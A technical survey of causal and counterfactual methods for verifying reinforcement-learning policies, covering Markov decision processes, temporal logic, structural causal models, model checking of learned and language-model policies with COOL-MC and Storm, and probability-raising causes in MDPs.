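# Causal and counterfactual reasoning in the verification of reinforcement-learning systems

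## Background: decision processes, temporal logic and causal models

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives rewards, and shifts towards the choices that earned more. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. A learned policy is usually a neural network, and an engineer can learn very little about how it will behave from reading its weights. Causal verification applies formal methods, the mathematical analysis of systems against precise requirements, to the failures of such policies. If a robot enters a forbidden area, for example, causal verification is used to investigate what caused the failure and whether another policy would have avoided it.

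Probabilistic model checking is a standard verification technique that computes the probability that a model satisfies a formal requirement. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) trace the technique from the 1980s, when people used it mainly to verify randomised algorithms, to its later use in communication protocols, pacemakers and mobile robots. They also describe a growing exchange with reinforcement learning, which often uses the same models.

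Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) write in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* that model checking shows whether a system meets its specification and gives a justification, such as a violating run, but usually doesn't explain why. They distinguish two directions of causal analysis. Backward analysis looks for the causes of an effect that has already happened, which suits debugging after an accident. Forward analysis considers every way the system might develop and measures the power of events over the outcome, which suits the design stage. Work on reinforcement-learning systems includes both, and both start from the same kind of model.

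### Decision processes and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states, one of them initial, and a finite set of actions, at least one of which is available in each state. For each state s and available action a, the transition function δ gives a probability distribution over next states, where δ(s, a)(s′) is the probability of moving to s′ after taking a in s. Labels such as "goal" or "hazard" mark the states that matter to the requirement being verified.

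*Probabilistic Model Checking*, an earlier textbook chapter by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, has a running example small enough to work by hand, in which a robot moves on a grid of three columns and two rows. The squares are numbered s0, s1, s2 along the top row and s3, s4, s5 along the bottom. The robot starts in s0. If it tries to go south, it reaches s3 with probability 0.8, slips to s1 with probability 0.1 and slips to s4 with probability 0.1. If it tries to go east, it reaches s1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays in s0. From s1, going east always leads to s2. From s4, going west leads to s3 with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves the robot in s4. The robot cannot leave s2 or s3. Square s1 is labelled hazard, and s2 and s3 are labelled goal.

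A path is an alternating sequence of states and actions, for instance s0, south, s4, west, s3. An observed path is one recorded from an actual run. The MDP alone does not give a path a probability, because it does not specify how the robot chooses between actions such as south and east. A policy, also called a strategy, scheduler or adversary in verification papers, specifies this. In its most general form, a policy maps the history so far to a probability distribution over the available actions. A policy is memoryless if it depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it always picks a single action.

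The memoryless, deterministic policy "south in s0, east in s1, west in s4" fixes every choice, so only chance remains. The resulting model is the induced Markov chain, in which the path just given has probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Verifying a learned policy means analysing the Markov chain it induces.

Memory matters when a requirement has a deadline. If the robot is in s4 with two moves left to reach a goal square, two attempts at west succeed with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. East is better, because it takes the robot to s5, and north from there leads to the goal square s2 with probability 0.9. With one move left, only west can succeed, so the best policy's choice in s4 depends on how many moves are left. This policy reaches a goal within three steps of the start with probability 0.99.

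### Temporal logic

Requirements on a policy concern whole runs, and temporal logic is the formal language for them. Three operators carry most of the load:

- F φ ("eventually φ") holds on a path if φ holds at some point along it.
- G φ ("always φ") holds if φ holds at every point.
- φ₁ U φ₂ ("φ₁ until φ₂") holds if φ₂ holds at some point and φ₁ holds at every point before that.

"Until" is enough to define both F ("eventually") and G ("always"). F φ is "true until φ", and G φ is "not eventually not φ". A superscript adds a deadline, so F≤10 goal requires the robot to reach a goal within ten steps.

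These formulas are true or false of a single path. The probability operator P turns them into statements about a model. For the robot, one such statement is

P≥0.9 [ ¬hazard U goal ]

or in words: with probability at least 0.9, the robot reaches a goal square and stays off the hazard until it does. Under the policy above, the robot goes straight to s3 with probability 0.8. With probability 0.1 it slips to s4, and from there repeated attempts at west bring it to s3 sooner or later. The remaining 0.1 is the slip onto the hazard. The total is 0.9, so the formula holds with nothing to spare. The weaker requirement F goal has probability 1, because the robot that slips to s1 still goes on to s2.

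The meaning of a P formula depends on whether the policy is fixed. An induced Markov chain gives one probability to compare with the bound. For the MDP itself, the bound must usually hold under every policy, as Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021) define it in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*. The grid fails the requirement under this convention because a robot that always tries east from s0 can leave the square only by entering the hazard. A model checker can also compute Pmax, the highest probability that any policy achieves, which is again 0.9 here.

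PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic) is the basic logic built around this operator. Each temporal operator must appear directly under a P, but P formulas can be nested. For example, P≥0.9 [ F P≥0.99 [ G ¬hazard ] ] requires that the robot, with probability at least 0.9, reaches a state from which it stays safe with probability at least 0.99. PCTL* lets temporal operators combine freely under a single P. For example, G (alarm → F reset) is a path formula in PCTL*, meaning that whenever the alarm sounds, a reset eventually follows.

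Suppose the robot follows the policy above, tries to go south, and slips onto the hazard. The policy was already the best available, at 0.9, but that figure describes the population of runs. It does not determine whether this run would have gone better if the robot had tried east.

### Causal models and three kinds of question

Posing that question precisely requires a structural causal model (SCM), a formalism due to Judea Pearl. An SCM has exogenous and endogenous variables. Exogenous variables are unobserved noise, determined outside the model and drawn from a fixed distribution. Each endogenous variable has an equation that computes its value from its direct causes and some of the noise. The equations contain no cycles, so a given draw of the noise determines the value of every endogenous variable. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant or another rule and leaves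 the other equations unchanged.

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) uses a clinic example to show why the equations matter. A single noise variable U, uniform between 0 and 1, represents a patient's age. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest patients, those with U of at least 0.8, and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient recovers under treatment 0 if U is below 0.4, and under treatment 1 if U is below 0.4 − η, where η is between 0 and 0.4. If η is 0.1, three questions about treatment 0 have three different answers.

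If we condition on the treatment patients received, treatment 1 looks far better. Nobody who received treatment 0 recovers, because all of them are too old. Among those who received treatment 1, the recovery rate is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%.

If the clinic forces the same treatment on everyone, age no longer influences who gets which treatment. The recovery rate is then 40% under treatment 0 and 30% under treatment 1, which reverses the ranking in the observed data. The notation P(Y | do(X = x)) means that X is forced to take the value x, whereas P(Y | X = x) means that X is observed to have that value.

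Suppose a patient received treatment 1 and did not recover. Would this patient have recovered if the physician had chosen treatment 0? The outcome under treatment 1 implies that this patient's U lies between 0.3 and 0.8. Treatment 0 would have worked only if U was below 0.4, which is a fifth of that range. The probability of recovery is therefore 20%, compared with 0% for the first question and 40% for the second.

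Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, call this ladder of seeing, doing and imagining the Pearl Causal Hierarchy, whose levels are observational, interventional and counterfactual. A model sufficient to answer questions on one level is also sufficient for those on the levels below, but higher-level questions generally cannot be reduced to lower-level ones. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, also distinguish the top two levels by time. Interventional quantities concern what will happen after a change, while counterfactual quantities concern what might have happened on a run that is already over.

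An MDP fits into this scheme once one unrolls it over time. The state and the action at each step become endogenous variables. The policy is the equation for the action, and the equation for the next state takes the current state, the action and a fresh draw of noise:

next state = f(state, action, noise)

Switching to another policy is then an intervention on the action equations. These equations are necessary for answering the backward-looking question, but they add little to ordinary model checking for forward-looking ones. The transition probabilities of an MDP already describe what follows when the agent takes an action, whatever its reason for taking it, so the effect of a new policy from now on is a probability in another induced Markov chain. The problem in the clinic example recurs, however, when someone estimates the MDP from records in which a hidden variable influenced both the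 action and the outcome.

### Replaying a failed run

Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals has three steps, and the calculation for the single patient went through all of them:

1. Infer the noise: work out which values of the unobserved variables are compatible with what happened. The textbook name is abduction.
2. Change the model: apply the intervention, for example by replacing the policy.
3. Predict: run the changed model with the inferred noise.

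The steps are easiest to follow for a robot that moves in a continuous plane. Its next position is its current position plus its action plus a random disturbance, each a pair of coordinates:

next state = state + action + noise

The unsafe region contains every position whose first coordinate is at least 1 and whose second is at least 2. The robot starts at (0, 0), takes three actions and ends at (1.3, 2.1), inside the region. The equation is a sum, so the noise at each step equals the state reached, minus the previous state, minus the action. For the first step, this gives (0.1, 0.5) − (0, 0) − (0, 1) = (0.1, −0.5).

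Another policy might choose a shorter first move, the same second move, and a third move that steers back slightly. The replay adds the same disturbances to these new actions.

| Step | Action taken | State reached | Noise recovered | New action | State reached in the replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.1, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0.1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (0.8, 1.75) | (−0.3, 0.25) | (1, 1) | (0.8, 1.25) |
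| 3 | (0, 0) | (1.3, 2.1) | (0.5, 0.35) | (−0.4, −0.2) | (0.9, 1.4) |

The replayed run ends at (0.9, 1.4), and none of its states lies in the unsafe region. The other policy would therefore have avoided the violation on this run, given the same random outcomes. However, it changed more actions than necessary. Changing only the first action would have brought the robot to (1.3, 1.6), and changing only the third would have brought it to (0.9, 1.9), both of which are safe.

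The three original actions add up to (1, 2), the corner of the unsafe region. If the noise is Gaussian with mean zero and independent in the two coordinates, a robot that repeats those actions in a fresh run ends in the region with probability 1/4, however strong the noise is. This interventional probability averages over all the noise the robot might encounter. The counterfactual keeps the noise from one run fixed, and here it gives a definite yes or no.

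It also assumes that the disturbance would have been the same whatever the robot did. This is reasonable for a gust of wind, but wheels that slip more the harder they turn would need a different form of equation, which could change the result of the replay.

The example was easy because the state, action and next state determine the noise exactly. This is not true in an MDP with finitely many states. For example, the robot on the grid tried to go south from s0 and slipped onto the hazard at s1. Let the noise again be a number U, uniform between 0 and 1, and let the equation for "south" send the robot to s1 if U is below 0.1, to s4 if U is between 0.1 and 0.2, and to s3 otherwise. This equation gives the correct transition probabilities. But from the slip we can infer only that U was below 0.1, so the first step of the procedure yields a range of values instead of the single value it gave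 for the continuous robot.

The choice of equation is a more serious problem. One equation for "east" sends the robot to s1 when U is below 0.6 and leaves it in s0 otherwise. Under this equation, the robot that slipped would have hit the hazard anyway. Another equation leaves the robot in s0 when U is below 0.4 and sends it to s1 otherwise, so the same robot would have stayed in s0, unharmed. Both equations give "east" its probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and therefore define the same MDP, but they imply opposite outcomes for this run.

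Oberst and Sontag show that this problem is general for random choices among several outcomes. Many SCMs fit the same transition probabilities but imply different counterfactuals, and no amount of transition data can distinguish them. Answering a counterfactual question therefore requires an assumption about the mechanism. The usual assumption is the Gumbel-max model, which Oberst and Sontag proposed for this purpose. PCFTL, a temporal logic with what-if operators, relies on it.

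## How a learned policy is model-checked

The causal methods extend ordinary model checking, which already works on learned policies. The inputs are an MDP, a trained policy and a formula. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presented an open-source tool of the same name that connects reinforcement-learning software to Storm, a general-purpose probabilistic model checker. The user writes the MDP in the PRISM language, where each command gives a condition on the state, an action, and the probabilities of the possible next states.

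### From a neural network to a Markov chain

Storm cannot read a neural network, but it can read a Markov chain. COOL-MC therefore builds the induced chain by running the network on one state at a time:

1. Start from the initial state.
2. Feed the state to the network and note which action it selects.
3. Look up that action in the MDP, and add its possible next states to the chain with their probabilities.
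4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new state until none is left.
5. Pass the chain and the formula to Storm.

The tool expands only the actions that the policy selects, so the induced chain can be much smaller than the MDP. Gross (2026), in a case study also titled *COOL-MC*, trained a policy to maintain three bridges for 20 years on a shared budget. Each year the policy chooses doing nothing, minor work, major work or replacement for each bridge. The MDP has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions. For the formula "some bridge eventually fails", the induced chain has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, and building and checking it took 51 seconds. The failure probability is 3.55%.

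COOL-MC only evaluates the network, so the network's size and architecture do not matter. But the policy must be memoryless, and the states and actions must be discrete.

### From the chain to a probability

A toy patient model from Gross (2026), *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, shows what Storm computes. The model has four states: 0, 1, survival and death. In state 0, treatment a0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.7 and to survival with probability 0.3. Treatment a1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.4 and to death with probability 0.6. In state 1, the only treatment leads to survival with probability 0.8 and to death with probability 0.2.

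Take the policy that chooses a0, and write x(s) for the probability of eventually reaching survival from state s. Each value is the average of the values of the next states, weighted by their probabilities:

x(survival) = 1
x(death) = 0
x(1) = 0.8 · x(survival) + 0.2 · x(death) = 0.8
x(0) = 0.7 · x(1) + 0.3 · x(survival) = 0.86

Death gets the value 0 because no path leads from it to survival. An "until" formula is computed the same way, except that every state that breaks the condition before the target is reached also gets the value 0.

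We could have added up the paths by hand here, but not if the chain had loops. Suppose the treatment in state 1 leaves the patient there with probability 0.5, saves the patient with probability 0.4 and fails with probability 0.1. Infinitely many paths now lead to survival, but state 1 still has a single equation, x(1) = 0.5 · x(1) + 0.4, and its solution is again 0.8.

### One policy, every policy, or one decision

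The value 0.86 is a verdict on one fixed policy. To find the best that any policy can do, the model checker takes the maximum over actions in each equation:

x(0) = max(0.7 · x(1) + 0.3, 0.4 · x(1)) = max(0.86, 0.32)

So Pmax is 0.86, and taking the minimum instead gives a Pmin of 0.32.

Model checkers usually solve such equations by value iteration, which starts from 0 everywhere except the target and applies the equations repeatedly. In the example with the loop, x(1) takes the values 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75 as it approaches 0.8. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) explains that popular model checkers had no sound rule for stopping this process until about a decade ago, so they could stop far below the true value. To avoid this, a model checker can compute a second sequence that approaches the value from above,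 here 1, 0.9, 0.85, 0.825 and 0.8125, and stop when the two sequences are close enough.

Comparing a policy's own probability with Pmin and Pmax shows how close the policy is to the best possible one in the model. The full sepsis model, which researchers estimated from about 17,000 patient records, has 717 states and 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. Gross found that the probability of survival ranges from 0.633 to 0.8751 over all policies, and that the trained policy reaches 0.8751. About one patient in eight therefore dies in this model even under the best policy. Reinforcement learning deserves little credit for the trained policy's result, because training began by imitating an optimal policy that Storm had computed, and a safeguard then replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. For the bridges, the lowest possible failure probability is 0, so the trained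 policy's 3.55% is entirely avoidable in the model.

COOL-MC can also give bounds for a policy that receives imprecise information. If a taxi's sensor cannot distinguish fuel levels 8, 9 and 10, the tool allows every action that the policy would select at any of those levels. The result is a small MDP instead of a Markov chain, so model checking gives a best and a worst case.

Other checks leave out the environment. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls them step-wise, because each concerns a single decision. The engineer specifies a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and the verifier looks for an input that produces a forbidden output. For a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, the inputs might be all sensor readings close to the true one, and the forbidden output might be "forward". Exact solvers find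 a violating input or prove that none exists, but the problem is NP-hard, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Faster tools compute outer bounds on the network's outputs. If the bounds rule out "forward", the policy is safe on the whole input set; otherwise the tool splits the set into smaller pieces and checks each one.

A step-wise proof needs no environment model, but it cannot show what a series of decisions leads to. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as errors build up over a long run. A policy can also fail a step-wise check in a state it never reaches.

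Multi-step methods analyse the policy and the environment together, as COOL-MC does. Some propagate sets of reachable states through known dynamics. Others use certificates from control theory, such as barrier functions, which prove that a system never leaves a safe region. The guarantees also differ. A sound method never declares an unsafe policy safe, a complete method always reaches an answer, and a probabilistic method may be wrong with a small, stated probability. COOL-MC's 3.55% reflects chance in the environment, and Storm computes it up to a small numerical error, so it is not a probabilistic guarantee in this sense. Multi-step tools are much rarer than step-wise ones, with only three entries in the survey's comparison, and they have no standard benchmarks.

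Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe a trade-off between rigour and scale. Model checking on a discrete abstraction is the most formal approach but scales worst. Reachability analysis and certificates scale better. Monitoring a robot while it runs, or searching for a failing run, scales further but proves less. They add that many verifiers accept only fairly small feedforward networks, while current robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models. COOL-MC doesn't have this restriction, so it can check a language model.

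### Policies given or written by language models

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, replaced the policy network with a language model. For each reachable state, their tool writes a prompt with the rules and the current situation, and a parser turns the reply into an action. They fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always gets the same reply. The verification result applies to the model, the prompt and the parser together.

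The experiments tested five small open models of roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on three tasks. A taxi must not run out of fuel, a walker on a slippery frozen lake must not fall into the water, and a trader must not go bankrupt. The table gives the probability of failure.

| Policy | Taxi: out of fuel | Frozen lake: in the water | Stock market: bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
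| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

On the frozen lake, Mistral's policy never reaches the goal, since its chain has only four states and the goal is at least six moves from the start. The four states and ten transitions fit an agent that always chooses to move up and slides back and forth along the top row. Its result of 0 looks like the best in its column because the formula covers only falling into the water, and a policy can satisfy it without attempting the task.

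The chains were small, with at most 691 states, and the language models took up most of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, needed more than four hours for the 17 states of the frozen lake.

More recently, Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had language models write policies rather than act as policies. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro received the PRISM model and the formula, and wrote out every weight of a small neural network without any training. Storm then checked the network. The main experiment used the frozen lake, a taxi with two jobs and the stock market, with up to 14,551 MDP states. In all 18 runs, the first network reached the best probability any policy can attain, which was 0.822 for reaching the goal on the frozen lake and 1 for the other two tasks.

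A harder requirement forbids the taxi to carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel until it has finished both jobs:

P≥1 [ ¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2 ]

All six runs ended with a network that satisfies the requirement. In one run, the language model's first network already satisfied it, although it selected an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. The language model then edited the weights to match a list of optimal actions, which raised the share to 98.4% but reduced the probability of satisfying the requirement from 1 to 0. After one round of feedback from Storm, the probability returned to 1. The share of optimal actions counts every state equally, but the probability depends only on the states that the policy reaches, where a single wrong action can be enough to break the requirement.

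Model checking can also be applied to text generation. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) represents a model's successive token choices as a Markov chain, omits unlikely continuations, and proves a bound on the resulting error. The chain does not include an environment, so the results cover what the model generates but not the consequences of acting on it.

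### When the transition probabilities are unknown

Engineers often have no table of transition probabilities, only a simulator or a physical system that returns one next state per trial. Statistical model checking works from sampled runs, and Brázdil and colleagues use samples to compute upper and lower bounds on Pmax, with a small chance of error. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) asked whether samples can also yield a proof that a given policy reaches its target with probability 1.

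The proof is a ranking function V, which gives each state a non-negative number. Outside the target, the expected value of V must fall by at least some fixed amount at every step. Since V cannot fall below 0, the policy must eventually reach the target. The expected number of steps to the target is one such function. For example, if each attempt to reach a goal succeeds with probability 0.6, the expected number of attempts is 5/3. After one attempt, the expected number remaining is 0.4 × 5/3 = 2/3, which is 1 less.

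Samples alone cannot establish such a proof. Suppose a policy enters a state that it leaves for the target with probability ε per step. Until the exit appears in the data, the state looks the same as a trap. Seeing the exit with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 samples if ε is one in a thousand, and about 3 million if it is one in a million. Since ε is unknown, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough. Akshay and colleagues show that checking a proposed ranking function is no easier.

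A known lower bound on all non-zero transition probabilities removes the obstacle, provided the policy reaches the target with probability 1 from every state. One can then estimate the MDP from samples, compute the expected number of steps to the target, V, in the estimated model, and use V as the ranking function for the real system. This is valid if the total error in the estimated probabilities is less than 1/B, where B is the largest value of V.

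If the lower bound is 0.1 and the farthest state is five steps from the target, the procedure requires a total error of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and this requirement tightens exponentially with distance. The condition seems too strict in practice, because the ranking function was valid in all seven MDPs tested, although the condition held in only four.

### What the verdict covers

A model-checking result applies only to the environment that was modelled and the formula that was checked. Gross cautions that the bridge study uses artificial deterioration rates, so its 3.55% figure does not describe real bridges. The sepsis model groups patients into 716 clinical states and reflects treatment between 2001 and 2012. Even a small change to the task can alter the result. Gross took the six taxi networks written for two jobs and checked them on a three-job version. Four finished all three jobs with probability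 1, and the other two did so with probability 0. Checking the two-job formula could not reveal this difference, because it appears only after the second job.

The number of states is the main practical limit. In one benchmark that Gross and colleagues used, an agent must avoid two moving obstacles on a grid. Three positions on a 10 × 10 grid give 100³, or a million, combinations. The MDP was too large for Storm on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, but the induced chain took 52 minutes to build and 4 minutes to check. On a 12 × 12 grid, the chain has almost three million states, and the check failed. Fixing the policy removes the alternative actions, but it doesn't reduce the number of states much if the policy can still reach nearly all of them. The trained sepsis policy, for instance, reaches all 717.

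Even a successful check gives only a probability and does not explain it. To learn more about the bridge policy, Gross altered its input so that it always acted as if the final four years had begun. The failure probability rose from 3.55% to 7.54%, which suggests that the policy neglects maintenance towards the end. This intervention also gives only a probability. It does not identify the states that make a collapse more likely, or show whether an earlier repair would have prevented a particular collapse.

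## Causes as states that raise the probability of an effect

For the bridge policy, the natural candidates for causes are the states from which a collapse is more likely than it was at the start. This idea comes from philosophy. In a theory Patrick Suppes published in 1970, an event is a *prima facie* cause of a later event if the first event has a positive probability and the later event is more probable once the first has happened. These conditions concern order and probability, so temporal logic can express them and a model checker can test them.

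### Causes written as formulas

Kleinberg and Mishra (2012), in *The Temporal Logic of Causal Structures*, took this step for Markov chains. The cause c and the effect e can be any PCTL formulas, so a cause may be a whole pattern of events. One of their examples is a gene that becomes active within four time units after two other genes have stayed in a certain state until a third switched on. The formula c is a prima facie cause of e if, for some probability p:

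1. the system reaches a state where c holds with probability above 0;
2. whenever c holds, e follows at least one step later with probability at least p;
3. from the initial state, e has a probability below p.

The one-step delay in the second condition puts the cause before the effect. Without it, a state where both c and e hold would count as evidence that c leads to e.

These conditions admit many false causes. If one event raises the probability of two others, the earlier of the two will seem to cause the later one. Suppes therefore discarded a candidate cause if some earlier event accounts for the effect equally well, but a single such event can then rule out a candidate that still makes a difference with respect to hundreds of other factors. The philosopher Ellery Eells proposed averaging the candidate's influence over every combination of the other relevant factors. There are 2ⁿ combinations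 of n factors, so this average is infeasible to compute when the factors are thousands of genes.

Kleinberg and Mishra compare the candidate with one rival at a time. For every other prima facie cause x of the same effect, they compute

ε(x) = P(e | c and x) − P(e | not c and x)

and then average these differences. A candidate with a low average is insignificant. To decide how low is too low, they assume that most candidates are insignificant, estimate from the data how the scores of such candidates are spread, and keep only scores that this spread makes very unlikely.

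They tested the method on simulated neurons, where the true connections were known. In one data set of 100,000 firings, the method found 641 prima facie causes, of which ten were real connections. Only those ten scored more than three standard deviations above the mean, although seven others also had an estimated false discovery rate of zero. Across all the data sets, just under 1% of the method's discoveries were false. The figure was 51% for the Granger test, which checks whether one time series helps to predict another, and 96% for the PC algorithm, which infers a causal graph from statistical independence.

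The drop from 641 candidates to ten shows that a raised probability is weak evidence of causation by itself. Passing the filter doesn't prove causation either, because the score is an average over all rival causes, and one rival that completely explains the candidate away may hardly change it. Kleinberg and Mishra call the candidates that pass "significant" rather than genuine.

### Strict and global causes in an MDP

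In a Markov chain, the probabilities of the effect before and after the cause are fixed, but in a Markov decision process both depend on the policy. *Foundations of Probability-Raising Causality in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek, 2022) therefore requires a cause to raise the probability of the effect under every policy that can reach the cause.

Their definitions start from a set Eff of effect states, which are all terminal, meaning that the run ends there. Cause is a non-empty set of other states. Write Pr_σ for probabilities under a policy σ. Cause is a **global probability-raising cause** of Eff if every policy σ that reaches Cause with positive probability satisfies

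Pr_σ(F Eff | F Cause) > Pr_σ(F Eff)

Cause is a **strict probability-raising cause** if each of its states passes the test separately. For every state c in Cause, and every policy σ that can reach c before any other state in Cause,

Pr_σ(F Eff | ¬Cause U c) > Pr_σ(F Eff)

Both definitions also require that each state in Cause can be the first cause state a run visits, since a state that always comes after another cause state is redundant. They do not need a separate condition that the cause comes before the effect, because a run ends when it reaches the effect.

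The right-hand side is the overall probability of the effect, including runs that visit the cause. As Baier and colleagues point out in their 2021 survey, this is a weighted average of the effect's probabilities with and without the cause. The effect's probability given the cause therefore exceeds the overall probability exactly when it exceeds the probability in runs that miss the cause.

A small Markov chain shows how the two definitions come apart. A run visits state c₁ with probability 1/3, visits c₂ with probability 1/3, and reaches the effect without visiting either with probability 1/12. The effect is certain from c₁ and has probability 1/4 from c₂. Its overall probability is

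1/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/2

State c₁ raises this to 1, so {c₁} is a cause in both senses. State c₂ lowers it to 1/4, so {c₂} is a cause in neither. But for the set {c₁, c₂}, the probability of the effect is

(1/3 + 1/12) / (2/3) = 5/8

which is more than 1/2. The pair is a global cause but not a strict one, because c₁ makes up for c₂.

Baier and colleagues recommend the strict definition for finding states that a system should avoid. Including c₂ would be a mistake there, because reaching it makes the effect less likely. The global definition, which counts c₂ as part of the cause, suits cases where the states have to be treated as a group. For example, a sensor may be unable to tell c₁ from c₂, so that an alarm has to cover both or neither. Or an investigator may want to know which of several agents brought about the effect, and the candidate causes are then the sets of states that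 each agent controls.

Every strict cause is also a global cause, since an average of numbers above a threshold is also above that threshold. The two definitions are the same for a single state. The initial state cannot be a cause because every run visits it, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. Some systems have no cause, such as a chain in which every non-terminal state leads to the effect with the same probability.

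### One policy can refute a cause

The definition is strict because its condition must hold for every policy. A candidate fails if even one policy, however strange, reaches it and has an overall effect probability of 0 or 1.

Consider an MDP in which a run reaches state s with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends without the effect. State s offers two actions. The risky action leads to the effect or to state c, each with probability 1/2, and c always leads back to s. The cautious action leads to the effect with probability 1/4 and otherwise ends the run. Is c a cause of the effect?

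Under a memoryless policy, returning from c to s is like arriving at s for the first time. If the effect has probability x from s, it also has probability x after a visit to c, but only x/2 at the start, because half of all runs never reach s. Every memoryless policy that reaches c therefore passes the test.

A policy that remembers whether it has visited s before can take the risky action the first time and the cautious action the second time. The effect then has probability 1/4 after c, but its overall probability is

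1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/4 = 5/16

This is higher than 1/4, so c is not a cause. The policy violates the condition by choosing actions that favor the effect before reaching c and actions that avoid it afterwards. This takes only one bit of memory. Baier and colleagues prove that one bit is always enough to refute a false cause, whether strict or global, although the policy may also have to choose some actions at random.

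This matters for a learned policy, which usually has no such memory. A state can fail the test in the MDP and still raise the probability of failure under the policy an engineer has trained. The engineer can check for this by testing the state in the Markov chain that the policy induces, but the result applies only to that policy. A state that passes the test in the MDP is a cause under any policy trained in the same environment, provided the policy can reach it. An intermediate option is to combine the MDP with an automaton that permits only certain patterns of actions, such as those found in the system's logs.

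### Checking a candidate

No algorithm can try infinitely many policies one after another. For a single state c, it is enough to look at the worst case, in which the policy does all it can to reach the effect before c and all it can to avoid it afterwards. The algorithm of Baier and colleagues finds this worst case with ordinary model checking:

1. Compute w, the lowest probability of the effect that any policy can achieve from c.
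2. Change the MDP so that c has only one action, which leads to the effect with probability w and otherwise ends the run harmlessly.
3. Compute q, the highest probability of the effect that any policy can achieve from the initial state of the changed MDP.
4. If q < w, then c is a cause. If q > w, it is not.
5. If q = w, delete every action that does not attain the highest probability. If the run can still reach c, then c is not a cause; otherwise it is.

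In the example above, the cautious action gives w = 1/4. In the changed MDP, the risky action gives the effect a probability of 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/4 = 5/8 from s, so q is 5/16. Since q > w, the algorithm rejects c. The policy with memory produced the same two values.

When q > w, the policy that attains q may never reach c, in which case it does not count as a counterexample. But one can mix it with a policy that reaches c, choosing the second so rarely that the overall probability stays above w. The mixture reaches c and violates the condition, so refuting a cause can require a policy that makes random choices.

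If some policy in an MDP can avoid the effect altogether from c, then w = 0 and c cannot be a probability-raising cause. From any such cause, therefore, every policy has a positive probability of reaching the effect.

To check a strict cause with several states, one runs the algorithm on each of them and confirms that each can be the first one visited. A global cause does not split up in this way, because a good state can compensate for a bad one, and how far it does so depends on how often the policy visits each. It helps to sort the runs into four groups:

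| | Effect occurs | Effect does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Run visits the cause | true positive (tp) | false positive (fp) |
| Run misses the cause | false negative (fn) | true negative (tn) |

If tp, tn, fp and fn are the probabilities of the four groups, the global condition is equivalent to tp · tn > fp · fn. For the pair {c₁, c₂}, this inequality is 5/12 · 1/4 > 1/4 · 1/12. In an MDP, all four probabilities depend on the policy. These probabilities are linear in the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state, but the condition multiplies them together. Finding a policy that violates the condition therefore requires solving a system with a quadratic constraint, while the strict check requires only the highest and lowest reachability probabilities.

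The complexity results of Baier and colleagues reflect this difference.

| Task | Strict causes | Global causes |
|---|---|---|
| Check a given set in a Markov chain | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Check a given set in an MDP | polynomial time | in coNP |
| Decide whether any cause exists | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Find the cause with the best recall | polynomial time | polynomial space; NP-hard to decide whether a given score can be beaten |
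| Find the cause with the best f-score | polynomial space; polynomial time in a Markov chain | polynomial space; NP-hard to decide whether a given score can be beaten |

Membership in coNP means that every false cause has a short certificate of failure, which a computer can check in polynomial time. *On probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, showed only that polynomial space is enough. Nobody has shown that the global check is hard, though similar quadratic systems are NP-hard to solve.

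Deciding whether any cause exists is easy, even for global causes. If a global cause exists, the state in it with the highest w is a strict cause by itself, so testing single states is enough.

### Good causes and bad ones

A set can satisfy the definition and still be of little use. A state that makes a crash certain is a cause even if it precedes only one crash in a million. Baier and colleagues therefore treat a cause as a classifier that predicts the effect whenever a run visits it, and they borrow the usual scores for classifiers:

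- **Precision** is tp / (tp + fp), the probability that the effect follows once the run has visited the cause.
- **Recall** is tp / (tp + fn), the share of effects that the cause precedes.
- **Coverage ratio** is tp / fn, the number of covered effects for each uncovered one.
- **F-score** is 2tp / (2tp + fp + fn), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

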